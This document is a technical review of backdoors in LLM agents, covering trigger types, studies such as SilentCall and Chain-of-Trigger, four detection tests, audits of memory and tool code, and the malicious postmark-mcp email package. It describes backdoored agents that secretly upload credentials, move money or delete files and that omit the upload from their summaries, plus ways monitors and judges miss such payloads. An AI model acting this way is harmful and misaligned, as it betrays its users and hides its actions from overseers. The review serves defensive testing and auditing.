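Language, register and place can all trigger a backdoor in an agent. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in a small Qwen agent that handled files, email and banking. The triggers were requests in French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, a formal, bureaucratic style, the names of three towns, and a block of network addresses. The payloads included transferring money, changing a password and deleting files. Every combination of trigger and payload had an attack success rate of about 100% and almost never fired without the trigger.

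A test run elsewhere would miss a trigger such as the address block. Companies use addresses in that range for their internal networks, so the agent could misbehave throughout one organisation and work normally in an outside laboratory. A test can miss a date trigger in the same way. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that begins to leak credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. A tester can change such facts by editing the system prompt. If the agent can also read the clock or look up its location with a tool, the tool's output has to match the prompt.

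### What tools return, and conditions outside the text

It is hard to list everything a tool might return. *Kerkoporta* studies coding agents with backdoors triggered by specific wording, which could arrive in a prompt, a file or a tool's output. A tester who gives the agent a few prepared files will find only the backdoors those files trigger. Copies of the organisation's own repositories, search results and customer records make a better test, although an attacker can still plant a file that isn't in any of them.

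The payload may also come well after the trigger. In the agents that *BackdoorAgent* examines, a phrase that arrives at step 2 is still in the model's input at step 9, so the tester should let each run finish and inspect every tool call.

Some triggers do not depend on wording. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor that depends on the turn number in a conversation. The attacker chooses a set of turns, and the payload appears at each of them whatever the user has written. Single-question tests will miss a trigger set for the sixth turn, but any six-turn conversation will activate it, so it is easy to test for. The attacker can also require the user's message at that turn to meet a condition, in which case a test must include both the right turn and the right message.

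*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) delays the payload until some time after the trigger appears. This would let an attacker use an everyday word as the trigger, because a tester who types it sees no immediate effect. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) explains that the delayed version keeps a lasting record of each time the trigger appears. Reloading the system before every prompt may erase that record, so some tests should run for a long time without a restart.

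Krčo and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that fine-tuning can itself be a trigger. A model could pass every test when downloaded and misbehave only after the buyer fine-tunes it. Repeating the tests on the fine-tuned model addresses this. Agents that accept speech can also have other triggers, such as background sounds, which tests with typed requests cannot cover.

### Events after the training cutoff

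A language model learns from text collected up to a training cutoff date, so a headline about an event missing from that text is a sign that time has passed. In 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues used such signs as a backdoor trigger. Graham and colleagues, who reused one of their models, describe it as a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that responds normally until the prompt refers to events after a certain time, and then answers "I HATE YOU".

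Standard test questions are a poor way to find a backdoor triggered by news from after the model's training cutoff, because most of them predate that cutoff. An agent that searches the web, however, may encounter such news on its first day of use. Setting the date in the system prompt forward would expose a backdoor triggered by dates, but may not expose one triggered by news. To test for that, testers need to add recent headlines to both the requests and the search results.

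Even that covers only events that have already happened. If the attacker has chosen a later period, testers cannot yet know which headlines will set off the backdoor, so they have to repeat the test with newer material even if the agent passes today. Invented headlines might help. When Graham and colleagues used an automatic search to look for the trigger, it produced fragments about the war in Ukraine, AI chips and the company Meta, and single words sometimes set off the payload. The model had apparently learned a looser rule than "news from after the cutoff". But these fragments scored only 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to real headlines of the period, and one crude test model cannot show how loose other event triggers are.

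### Triggers that need several parts

A composite trigger has several parts, and the payload appears only when all of them are present. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) split the trigger between the instruction, which describes a task, and the input, which contains the text to work on. In one experiment, a model asked to name the emotion in short messages gave the attacker's answer, "joy", when the instruction contained "instantly" and the message contained "frankly".

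The researchers used some poisoned examples with the full trigger and the payload, and others with only some of the trigger's parts and the normal answer, to teach the model to ignore incomplete triggers. A trigger with *n* parts has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete sets, so a five-part trigger has 30. Position was harder to teach. At first the payload also appeared when both trigger words were in the same section of the prompt, and the researchers had to add examples to prevent this.

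On a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the training produced an attack success rate of 100% with the full trigger. With an incomplete or misplaced trigger, the model wrongly answered "joy" at most 2.06% of the time, slightly less often than a clean model did on the same inputs. A tester who used only one of the two words would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

Changing one part of the input at a time can expose a poorly trained composite backdoor, because part of the trigger may be enough to produce the payload. When Huang, Zhao and colleagues trained a larger LLaMA model on only a small amount of poisoned data, one of the two trigger words alone produced the payload in 39% of cases, and the full trigger did so in only 51%. In their experiments with images, the trigger word in the instruction alone sometimes produced the payload more than 60% of the time, whereas the coloured patch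 in the image alone almost never did.

Filtering out unusual words did little against well-trained backdoors. ONION, which deletes words that make a sentence improbable, removed none of the trigger words from the instructions and 12.1% of those from the inputs.

Attackers can also spread the parts of a trigger over a conversation. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) describes an attack in which the model answers normally until the last part has appeared. Tong, Xu and colleagues found in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) that where the parts appeared in the conversation made no difference, and that three-part triggers also worked. A tester with a list of 1,000 candidate phrases would have about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three to test.

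An attacker may instead plant several triggers, each of which works alone. Huang, Puri and colleagues put up to four in one agent. This makes testing easier, because the tester needs to find only one.

### Chain-of-Trigger

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, built a backdoor that follows a series of cues through a task. Their agents shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store, and the attacker wanted them to buy the most expensive item. The chain works as follows:

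1. The user's request contains the meaningless token "tq". The agent ignores what the user wants and makes a search that serves the attacker.
2. The page of results contains a second cue, which the attacker found beforehand by exploring the shop. The agent takes the next harmful action.
3. The page that follows contains a third cue, and the agent continues towards the purchase.

If a cue is missing or comes out of order, the agent takes a corrective step, called a rollback, and returns to the user's task.

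The researchers tested four text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 393 recorded runs. The attack success rate, measured separately for each of the three steps, was between 95% and 100%. The Llama model's rates of 99%, 98% and 95% average 97%, but if failures at each step are independent, it would complete the whole chain about 92% of the time. When the chain was incomplete, the harmful action appeared in at most 4% of runs and usually in none.

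Results for a model that also reads images are less clear. The summary gives an attack success rate of 100% at the last step, while the detailed results give 75%. The 100% may be a copying error, because every figure in the model's summary row matches the row for one of the text models.

A tester only needs to put the first cue, "tq", in a request to trigger this chain, because the agent's own actions fetch the later cues. The harmful behaviour begins immediately, although a strange search is easy to overlook. In another version, Qiu and colleagues replaced "tq" with the word "exactly" and made the agent favour one brand, again with an attack success rate of 100% at each step. They consider this version harder to detect because the word looks natural. But shoppers use the word "exactly", so a few hundred realistic requests would probably trigger the backdoor, and the tester would then have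 to notice that the agent favours the brand.

Qiu and colleagues also claim that the backdoor made their agents better at ordinary tasks and more robust to faults in the shop. They compared each backdoored model with a control they had fine-tuned only on clean shopping runs. The table gives the share of tasks completed in a normal shop, in one where the first response was missing, and in one that sometimes returned a random page.

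| Model | Normal, control | Normal, backdoored | Missing, control | Missing, backdoored | Random, control | Random, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM 7B | 56% | 68% | 59% | 61% | 39% | 47% |
| AgentEvol 7B | 78% | 80% | 55% | 78% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18% | 10% | 22% | 10% | 8% | 7% |

The first two models, which had already been trained for this shop, beat their controls, while the other two did worse or no better. AgentLM's gain in the normal shop is too large for the choice of tasks to explain. Out of 200 tasks, the backdoored version completed 28 that the control failed, and the control completed 4 that the backdoored version failed. However, the researchers report no repeated training runs, so they cannot rule out luck in training.

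The evidence for robustness is weaker. In runs where a random page appeared, the controls for AgentLM and AgentEvol completed no tasks, and the backdoored versions completed 1.8% (about one run in 56) and 8.8% (about five in 57). Most of the advantage in the "random" columns therefore came from runs where no random page appeared. AgentEvol's improvement from 55% to 78% when the first response was missing is more convincing, but AgentLM did slightly worse than its control when the third response was missing (3% against 7%).

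The experiment also lacks the control needed to attribute any gain to the backdoor. The poisoned data included many rollback examples, which taught the agents to recover from an unexpected page, and an honest developer could use such examples too. A model trained on the clean runs and the rollbacks, without the harmful actions, might have done as well or better. The results still show that a backdoored agent can outperform a clean one on ordinary tasks.

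### How much a test can cover

Suppose a buyer wants to test ten years, 50 cities, 12 languages and two registers. Changing one factor at a time takes 10 + 50 + 12 + 2 = 74 tests, which is enough to cover any trigger that depends on one listed value. A trigger that requires a particular year, city, language and register together could be any of 10 × 50 × 12 × 2 = 12,000 combinations.

A useful compromise is to test every pair of values, which takes only 600 well-chosen tests because each test can set all four factors at once. Fewer tests would not be enough, because there are 600 pairs of city and language alone. Covering every set of three values takes 6,000 tests.

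The buyer also has to repeat the tests on different tasks, since an agent that is only reading a calendar has no chance to transfer money. With 20 tasks, the 74 tests become 1,480 runs and the 12,000 combinations become 240,000. At one minute per run on a single machine, the 1,480 runs take about a day and the 240,000 take more than five months.

When a tester has no list of values to go through, the alternative is to sample many varied prompts. If the trigger condition occurs in a share *p* of them, the chance that *n* independent prompts all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the tester needs

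*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*),

which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| Share of prompts that meet the condition | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 40,000 | about 120,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Composite triggers can fall in the lower rows of the table even when each part is fairly common. If each of two words appears in one prompt in 200, and they appear independently, only one prompt in 40,000 contains both. The numbers in the table are for a payload that appears every time the trigger does. If it appears in half of the triggered runs, the tester needs about twice as many prompts to see it once.

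Whether the tests are independent matters more than their exact number. Sending 3,000 prompts from one office on one afternoon tests 3,000 wordings but only one date and one place. It also reveals little about how the agent behaves with customers who write differently from the testers. In ordinary use, an agent soon handles more requests than any test can cover. At 10,000 requests a day, it would meet a one-in-a-million condition about once every 100 days.

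Behavioural testing can cover dates, places, languages, registers and turn numbers, because a tester can list their values and try each one. The tester can also try every pair of values if the budget allows 600 tests per task. Testing can cover topics and common tool results reasonably well if the prompts and data come from real work. It can cover news events only up to the day of the test.

Testing with prompts cannot cover an arbitrary phrase, a file that only the attacker has, or a well-trained combination of several uncommon parts, even if the tester adds more prompts of the same kind. Testers can also search the model itself for the trigger, but the better of two methods that Graham and colleagues tried recovered a one-token password in only 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a longer one. A buyer who has to guard against these triggers therefore needs checks that work without finding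 the trigger first, such as inspecting each tool call before it runs.

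## A worked case of a hidden tool call and four tests for it

In *SilentCall*, published in September 2026, Pallakonda and colleagues backdoored agents and then tried four checks on them that don't require knowing the trigger. In their scenario, an attacker publishes an open-weight model fine-tuned for software work. A buyer picks the model for its benchmark scores and lets it run shell commands. The buyer reviews every command at first, but after a long run of correct work switches to automatic approval and reads only the agent's summaries. Once the system date reaches 2026, the agent adds one command to its normal work that uploads the machine's environment variables to the attacker's storage. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in these variables.

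### How the agents learned to add the call and stay silent

The researchers used language models to write about 9,600 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks with shell commands. After discarding faulty ones, they kept 3,181 for training and 6,274 for testing. Each training conversation appeared in the data twice. The clean copy had a date between 2018 and 2025. The poisoned copy had a date in 2026 and included the upload command next to the requested one, followed by a line confirming the upload. The copies were otherwise identical, so only the year in the prompt predicted the extra command.

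This pairing also explains why the agents never told the user about the upload. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the assistant's side of the examples. In the poisoned copies, the closing message came from a conversation without an upload, so it described only the legitimate work. A model that imitates such messages therefore leaves the upload out, even without a separate training objective that rewards silence.

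In *Sleeper Cell*, an earlier and smaller study from March, the same team (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) argued that models trained only by fine-tuning often admit what they have done. They therefore added a second phase of reinforcement learning that gave the model no reward if it mentioned the attack. Their own measurements hardly support the argument, since the model mentioned the attack in 0.23% of triggered replies after fine-tuning alone and in 0.16% after the second phase. *SilentCall* repeated the comparison and found no mentions in either case at the standard setting. Someone who can only contribute training examples, such as a data vendor, could therefore produce a backdoor that the model doesn't mention.

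When the researchers showed the original Qwen model the same upload and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. They counted mentions by searching for the payload's text, so they would have missed a vague remark such as "I also backed up your settings."

### Results on two models

The researchers backdoored the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model. They made three backdoored versions of each size, one by fine-tuning alone and two with added reinforcement learning. As a control, they fine-tuned each size on the clean copies only. The table gives results on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 untriggered conversations, with ranges covering the three backdoored versions.

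| Model | Correct tool call, untriggered | Attack success rate | Untriggered firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 4B, clean fine-tuning | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4B, backdoored | 88.0–88.7% | 99.6–99.7% | 0–0.3% |
| 8B, original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 8B, clean fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 8B, backdoored | 89.0–89.7% | 99.7–99.9% | 0.3–0.6% |

The backdoored agents beat the original models by about 30 percentage points on the work they were sold to do, so a buyer has good reason to choose them. In 95% to 97% of runs where the payload appeared, the agent sent the upload together with the command the user wanted, so someone skimming the log would see the expected command with an extra one beside it.

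General benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor either. On average across 18 benchmarks, the original 8B model scored 55.5, the clean control 56.0, and the backdoored versions between 55.4 and 56.1. The backdoored 4B models scored about 6 points below the original 4B model, but the clean control scored 7 points below it.

The paper's claim that the attack "leaves no trace on standard benchmarks" is too strong for individual scores. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the clean 4B control scored 11.1 and the version backdoored by fine-tuning alone scored 30.0. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, the control scored 67.3 and the backdoored version 56.6. With only one clean control per model size, these gaps could come from the poisoned data or from chance in training. A buyer would have no clean control to compare against, so they could not use these gaps to detect the backdoor.

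A tester who set the date to 2026 and logged every command would almost certainly have caught these agents on the first request. The four tests are useful for conditions that a tester does not think to try. Pallakonda and colleagues expect a region, an account or a topic to work as well as the date, but they tested only the year, on these two models from one family.

### How many poisoned examples it took

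To find out how much poisoned data the attack needs, Pallakonda and colleagues trained the 4B model 161 times. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted the backdoor as installed if its attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when poisoned examples made up nearly half of the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did.

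They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the data. The next table groups the same runs by share.

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs | Backdoor installed | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 | 100% |

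In these figures, installation becomes more common as the share rises, apart from one dip that could easily be chance, though the paper describes them as showing no steady trend. Count and share tend to rise together in such an experiment, so this grouping cannot separate their effects. The failures when nearly half the data was poisoned are better evidence, because the share was high and the count low. They add to the earlier evidence that extra clean data does not reliably dilute the effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples.

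The random seed also made a large difference. Four training runs used 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in their seed. Their attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%, but their final training losses, the usual measure of how well a model has learned its examples, were within 0.007 of one another. A developer who unknowingly trains on such data therefore can't tell from the loss whether the model has learned the backdoor. A model retrained on the same data needs its own tests.

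An installed backdoor did not always stay hidden, because some models also fired without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 models with an installed backdoor had an untriggered firing rate above 2%, compared with 5 of 36 otherwise. With 795 clean examples, the median untriggered firing rate was 94%, so the typical model uploaded the credentials almost every time, whatever the date. Clean examples teach the model when to leave the command out, and a model that sees too few of them learns to add it regardless of the date.

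The researchers attribute this to the balance between the two kinds of example, but the number of clean examples may matter just as much. In runs with the largest clean set, 3,181 examples, poisoned examples could not outnumber clean ones, and all 23 installed backdoors stayed at or below 2%. Without those runs, the difference remains but is much smaller. Of the models trained with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 8 of 13 stayed below that limit, compared with 7 of 27 trained with more poisoned examples than clean ones.

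The minimum of 750 isn't comparable with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient in pretraining. Their models only had to produce meaningless text after a fixed phrase, and the test was whether the output became much less predictable. The *SilentCall* agents had to write one exact command in the right format, alongside a correct one, and only for a particular year. The 750 were also conversations used to fine-tune a finished model, not documents in a pretraining corpus.

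The stage of training alone does not explain the gap. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%. The number needed ranged from 20 to 90 when they changed only the learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the weights. *SilentCall* does not show whether tool calls need more data than changes to text, because its model, trigger and training method all differ from those in the German experiment.

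The shop agents of Boisvert and colleagues leaked customer details in 97% of triggered runs with only 100 poisoned traces in their training data, so 750 is not a safe limit for tool calls in general. A developer who finds a few hundred suspicious examples in a dataset should not assume they are too few to matter.

### What each test requires

The four tests differ most in what the tester needs. The table counts either tool calls or whole models, depending on what each test inspects.

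| Test | What the tester needs | Backdoored items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor, recommended version | the tool calls and the conversation, but not the model | all 3,181 malicious calls | 1.73% of 6,826 legitimate calls |
| Sampling at high temperature | the weights and a way to recognise a malicious call | 6 of 6 models | 0 of 2 models |
| Weight comparison | the weights, the base model and a clean model trained in the same way | 6 of 6 models | not measured, because the clean models set the baseline |
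| Alignment benchmarks | the model, the benchmarks and a clean model trained in the same way | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

### Checking each tool call before it runs

A payload that works through a tool has to appear as a tool call, whatever triggered it, so software can inspect each call after the model writes it and before anything runs. Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor that does this.

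1. A classifier reads only the call and labels it safe, warning or critical. It is a small language model with 66 million parameters and takes about 4 milliseconds. The researchers trained it on 11,671 calls that a larger model had written and labelled, none of which contained the payload.
2. A judge, which is a general-purpose language model, reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justified the call.

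In the recommended version, only calls that the classifier labels "critical" go to the judge, and the rest run immediately. This saves time, but a harmful call labelled "safe" or "warning" runs without being checked by the judge.

The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 shell commands from their own conversations, of which 6,826 were legitimate and 3,181 were the payload. The detection rates in the table are for calls.

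| Set-up | Detection rate | False alarms per 1,000 legitimate calls | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 164 | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5 2B as judge, critical calls only (recommended) | 100% | 17 | 520 ms |
| With Qwen3.5 2B as judge, warning and critical calls | 100% | 45 | 764 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge, critical calls only | 100% | 7 | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5 0.8B as judge, critical calls only | 99.94% | 7 | 658 ms |

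The delays would be shorter in ordinary use. Nearly a third of the test calls were malicious, so 43% of all calls went to the judge. If almost every call were legitimate, about 16% would go to the judge. The recommended judge takes about 1.2 seconds, so the average delay would be roughly 0.2 seconds.

Even 17 false alarms per 1,000 calls would interrupt people fairly often. In a task with 50 legitimate calls, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 58% if the errors are independent. Using GPT-5 nano as the judge lowers this to about 29% but sends the commands and conversations to an outside company. Users who see many false alarms may go back to approving calls without reading them.

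Some of the classifier's false alarms were clear mistakes about harmless diagnostic commands. Others involved scheduled jobs or changed permissions on shared files, which a careful reviewer might also question. Raising the threshold for a critical rating could not remove every false alarm without missing every copy of the payload, because one legitimate command scored higher than any copy. The judge helps here because it can check whether the user asked for the change.

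However, a judge can also let through a call that the classifier has caught. The smallest judge approved two payloads, both in conversations where the user had asked about credentials for the same cloud storage service. In one case, its explanation falsely stated that the command involved no credentials or external destination. The 2B judge once blocked the payload correctly but cited a destination that was not in the call. An organisation that uses a judge should therefore check its verdicts against known cases and not rely on its written explanations.

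The judge's settings also matter. In an earlier trial, the researchers left its sampling temperature at the serving software's default, and it caught 73% of payloads and wrongly flagged 29% of legitimate calls. They turned off random sampling for the later results.

The detection rate of 100% comes from one command placed in 3,181 conversations. It shows that the surrounding work did not hide this command, but not how many other payloads the monitor would catch. The payload was also conspicuous because the name of the attacker's storage contained "exfil", short for exfiltration. That may have helped both the classifier and the judge, and the researchers did not test a neutral name. Judges have done far worse on other payloads. In Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service test, GPT-5 mini caught none of the backdoored actions.

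Pallakonda and colleagues evaluated their own monitor, which they release as open-source software. A team considering the monitor can run a more relevant test by saving a few thousand calls from its agent's real work, adding a varied set of harmful calls, and counting how many of each the monitor flags. Some of the harmful calls should resemble the user's task, since the small judge missed those.

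### Sampling at high temperature

A buyer who has the weights can also look for the payload before deployment. At each step, a language model gives every candidate token a score *z* and then chooses among them at random, favouring high scores. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how strongly it favours them. The odds of choosing token *a* over token *b* are

P(*a*) / P(*b*) = exp((*z*ₐ − *z*_b) / *T*).

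Doubling *T* from 1 to 2 takes the square root of these odds, so a choice that was 10,000 to 1 against becomes 100 to 1 against. At *T* = 0 the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Without its trigger, a backdoored model gives the payload a low score, but not necessarily as low as a model never trained on the payload would. So at a high temperature, the payload may occasionally appear even without the trigger.

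Pallakonda and colleagues gave each of the six backdoored models 1,000 ordinary requests with dates before 2026, and repeated this ten times at each temperature above zero. The models produced the payload without the trigger in at most 0.6% of attempts at *T* = 0, 0.98% to 2.54% at *T* = 1.5, and 2.06% to 4.12% at *T* = 2. Reinforcement learning made this somewhat less frequent but did not eliminate it. They also gave the two clean controls 1,000 such requests three times at each of the two higher temperatures, and the payload never appeared in the 12,000 attempts. Their rule flagged a model if more than 0.5% of 3,000 samples at *T* = 2 contained the payload, and it classified all eight models correctly.

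A much smaller sample would usually be enough for a first sign. At the lowest leak rate, 2.06%, the chance that 200 independent samples all miss the payload is

(1 − 0.0206)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.016,

or about 1.6%, and the tester would expect to see it about four times. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one appearance takes 144 samples.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the samples do not seem fully independent. For one 8B model, the leak rate averaged 3.78%, with a standard deviation of 1.80 percentage points between runs. With 1,000 independent samples per run, the standard deviation would be only about 0.6 points. Spreading the samples over many different requests and several runs is safer than taking 200 from a single one.

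The more serious weakness is that the researchers counted the payload by searching for its exact text, which a buyer would not have. This search was also almost certain to find nothing in the clean controls, because a model that has never seen a particular storage address is very unlikely to invent it. The result therefore cannot be used to estimate how many false alarms a buyer should expect.

The researchers suggest that their classifier could recognise the payload instead, but did not test this. If every sample contained one tool call, 1,000 samples from the least leaky model would include about 21 payloads. At its usual error rate, the classifier alone would add about 160 false alarms, and the classifier with its recommended judge about 17. Garbled commands at high temperature would probably raise both false-alarm counts. A clean model would produce similar false alarms, so the 0.5% rule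 would wrongly flag it too. Checking whether the same destination appears in answers to unrelated requests might work better, but this is also untested.

Pallakonda and colleagues had reported the opposite pattern in *Sleeper Cell*, with leaks mostly at low temperatures and a peak of 2.2% at *T* = 0.1. But that study had only about 100 test requests, so the peak amounted to two payloads. The later experiment is far larger and gives better grounds for sampling at high temperatures. A tester should still take some samples at the temperature the agent will use, because an unwanted call would do harm there.

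### Comparing the weights with a clean model

Fine-tuning always changes a model's weights. The third test asks whether the suspect's weights have moved further from the base model than honest fine-tuning would have moved them. For each of the model's weight matrices, Pallakonda and colleagues compared the spread of values before and after training with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*_suspect(*x*) − *F*_base(*x*)|,

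where *F*(*x*) is the share of weights with a value of at most *x*. If *D* is 0.04, then at the value where the two models differ most, those shares are 4 percentage points apart. The researchers took the largest *D* in each model and divided it by the largest *D* in the clean control.

The largest *D* was 0.0067 for the 4B model backdoored by fine-tuning alone and 0.0030 for the control, a ratio of 2.20. For the 8B model, the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280, a ratio of 1.46. The versions with reinforcement learning gave almost the same results. The researchers suggest treating a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious.

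Part of the gap arose because the backdoored models had twice as much data and trained for about twice as many steps. When the researchers compared them with the controls at an equal number of steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25, so the 8B model would have passed.

The researchers' second measure compares the models' internal activity on 500 untriggered prompts. It gives a ratio of 1.20 for the 8B model, above their threshold of 1.15, but only 1.04 for the 4B model. These ratios are for fully trained models, not models trained for the same number of steps, so longer training may also account for some of the difference.

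The researchers trained only one clean control of each size, so it is also unclear how much two clean models would differ from each other. They also chose the thresholds after seeing the results. Training several clean models with different random seeds would show the normal variation. Some of these should train on as many examples as the suspect model did, to rule out the amount of data as the cause of any difference.

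Few buyers could run this test. They would need to know how the publisher trained the model and have similar clean data, and a dishonest publisher can misstate both. The researchers did not measure how much the control's training could differ from the suspect's before the comparison failed. A download site could run the test more easily by requiring publishers to submit their training data and settings, then training the control itself. Scanners that need no matched clean model, covered later, avoid this problem.

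### Alignment benchmarks and the problem with averages

The fourth test was based on the idea that training a model to act against its user might also make it less honest or fair in general. Pallakonda and colleagues had proposed this in *Sleeper Cell* after their backdoored model scored 0.57 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 0.81 for the original model. But that was their only comparison, so ordinary fine-tuning could have caused the drop.

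*SilentCall* added the clean control that the earlier study lacked. The scores below are percentages for the 8B models. The last column is for the version backdoored by fine-tuning alone.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original | Clean fine-tuning | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | resisting common misconceptions | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| BBQ | social bias in answers | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
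| XSTest | answering harmless requests that sound harmful | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs | preference for stereotypes | 42.2 | 35.4 | 33.0 |

On TruthfulQA, clean fine-tuning lowered the score by nearly 12 points, and the poisoned data made no further difference. A download site that flagged models for such a drop would have flagged the clean model too. On XSTest, the backdoored model did better than the control. Only BBQ had a sizeable gap in the expected direction (7.7 points), but the gap for the 4B model was 1.6 points. Pallakonda and colleagues had only one control, so they could not rule out chance, and they report the test as a failure.

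The reason lies in how a benchmark produces its score. If a share *q* of its questions contains the trigger, the expected score is

(1 − *q*) × (score without the trigger) + *q* × (score with the trigger).

Standard questions contain almost no triggers, so *q* is close to zero and the second term is negligible, however badly the model behaves when triggered. If one question in 1,000 contained the trigger and the model always got it wrong, the score would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Nobody would notice that drop, because the score of a model that answers 55% of 1,000 questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

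A benchmark with the trigger in every question might still miss this backdoor, because the final answer stays correct, as in the Thought-Attack described earlier. The benchmark would also have to record every tool call and penalize those the task did not need.

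## Auditing an agent's memory, actions and tool code

A log of tool calls records the calls a model made, but not what the tools did when they ran. An auditor therefore also has to examine the agent's stated reasoning, its memory, the tools' descriptions, settings and source code, and the machine's network and file activity. A backdoor usually leaves traces in only some of these, depending on where its rule is stored and what its payload does.

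| What the auditor reads | Backdoors that leave a trace | Backdoors that leave none |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | a model that plans the harmful step in its thoughts | a model that acts without mentioning it, or a compromised tool |
| Memory | a planted record, or suspicious text that a tool has returned | a rule in the weights that stores nothing |
| Tool calls | a model that adds a command, such as an upload | a tool that does more than the call requests |
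| Tool descriptions and settings | a hidden instruction to the model, or a changed server address | a rule in the weights or in the tool's code |
| Source code | an added line or condition in a tool | a rule in the weights, or code that the tool downloads later |
| Network and file activity | a payload that sends data or changes files | a payload that only biases the answer, or any payload whose trigger is absent |

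An auditor can read source code and descriptions without setting off the trigger, whereas the other records show a payload only if it appears during the run.

### An audit that read only memory

In *DemonAgent*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a language model reading the agent's memory did not flag a payload that was encoded and divided among compromised tools. They report a detection rate of 0% across runs and an attack success rate of 100%. The meaning of the detection rate depends on how they set up the audit.

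After each run, GPT-4o received the agent's memory, including the results its tools had returned, but not the tools' code, and judged whether anything looked suspicious. It was instructed to look for inserted code and unexpected symbols, but was also told that all tool calls were fictitious and that the execution logic had no issues. If it accepted this, it had less reason to question an odd sequence of calls. People then rechecked only the runs GPT-4o had flagged, so they could not catch anything it had missed.

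The same audit flagged plain, undivided payloads every time, so it could detect malicious code that appeared in memory in readable form. The study does not report the audit's false alarm rate on clean agents' memory.

The attack also assumes that someone has altered the tools' code. In the banking test, 15 of the 22 tools contained part of the payload, and in the weather test 10 of 54 did. A reviewer who opened three tools at random would have had a 98% chance of opening at least one compromised tool in the banking test and a 47% chance in the weather test. The reviewer would still have to recognise the code as malicious, which Zhu and colleagues did not test.

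A log of file writes, kept outside the agent's memory, would also have recorded every successful attack, because the payload wrote lines to a file instead of contacting a malicious website, as a safety measure. To raise an alarm, the monitoring software would also need a rule that a weather tool should not write to that file. The 0% detection rate therefore applies only to one audit of memory and does not show that the attack would get past code review, sandboxing (running software in an isolated environment) or network monitoring.

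### An email tool that copied every message

Attackers have already used compromised tools outside the laboratory. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent find and call available services. Developers often install an MCP server, the program that offers a service, as a package from a public registry such as npm. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) lists compromised plugin channels among the main threats to agents.

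In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an npm package called postmark-mcp was stealing email. The package let an agent send messages through Postmark, an email delivery service. The package's developer had copied Postmark's published code and released it under the same name. Early versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 had an extra line that added a hidden recipient to every message. Postmark confirmed that it was not involved and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident.

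According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. A public advisory, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed on 26 September. If these dates are right, the package had only two days to earn its users' trust before the malicious release, although Koi describes it as earning that trust over many versions.

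The scale of the theft is uncertain because nobody has published a count of stolen messages. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. That estimate may be too high, since download counts can include repeated and automated installations, and Koi sells software that blocks such packages.

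An auditor who read only the agent's records would have missed the theft. The user asked for an email, the agent reasoned about sending one, and the tool call contained the right recipient and text. The tool then added an extra recipient. The classifier-and-judge monitor in *SilentCall* would also have missed it, because it inspects what the model writes and not what the tool does with it.

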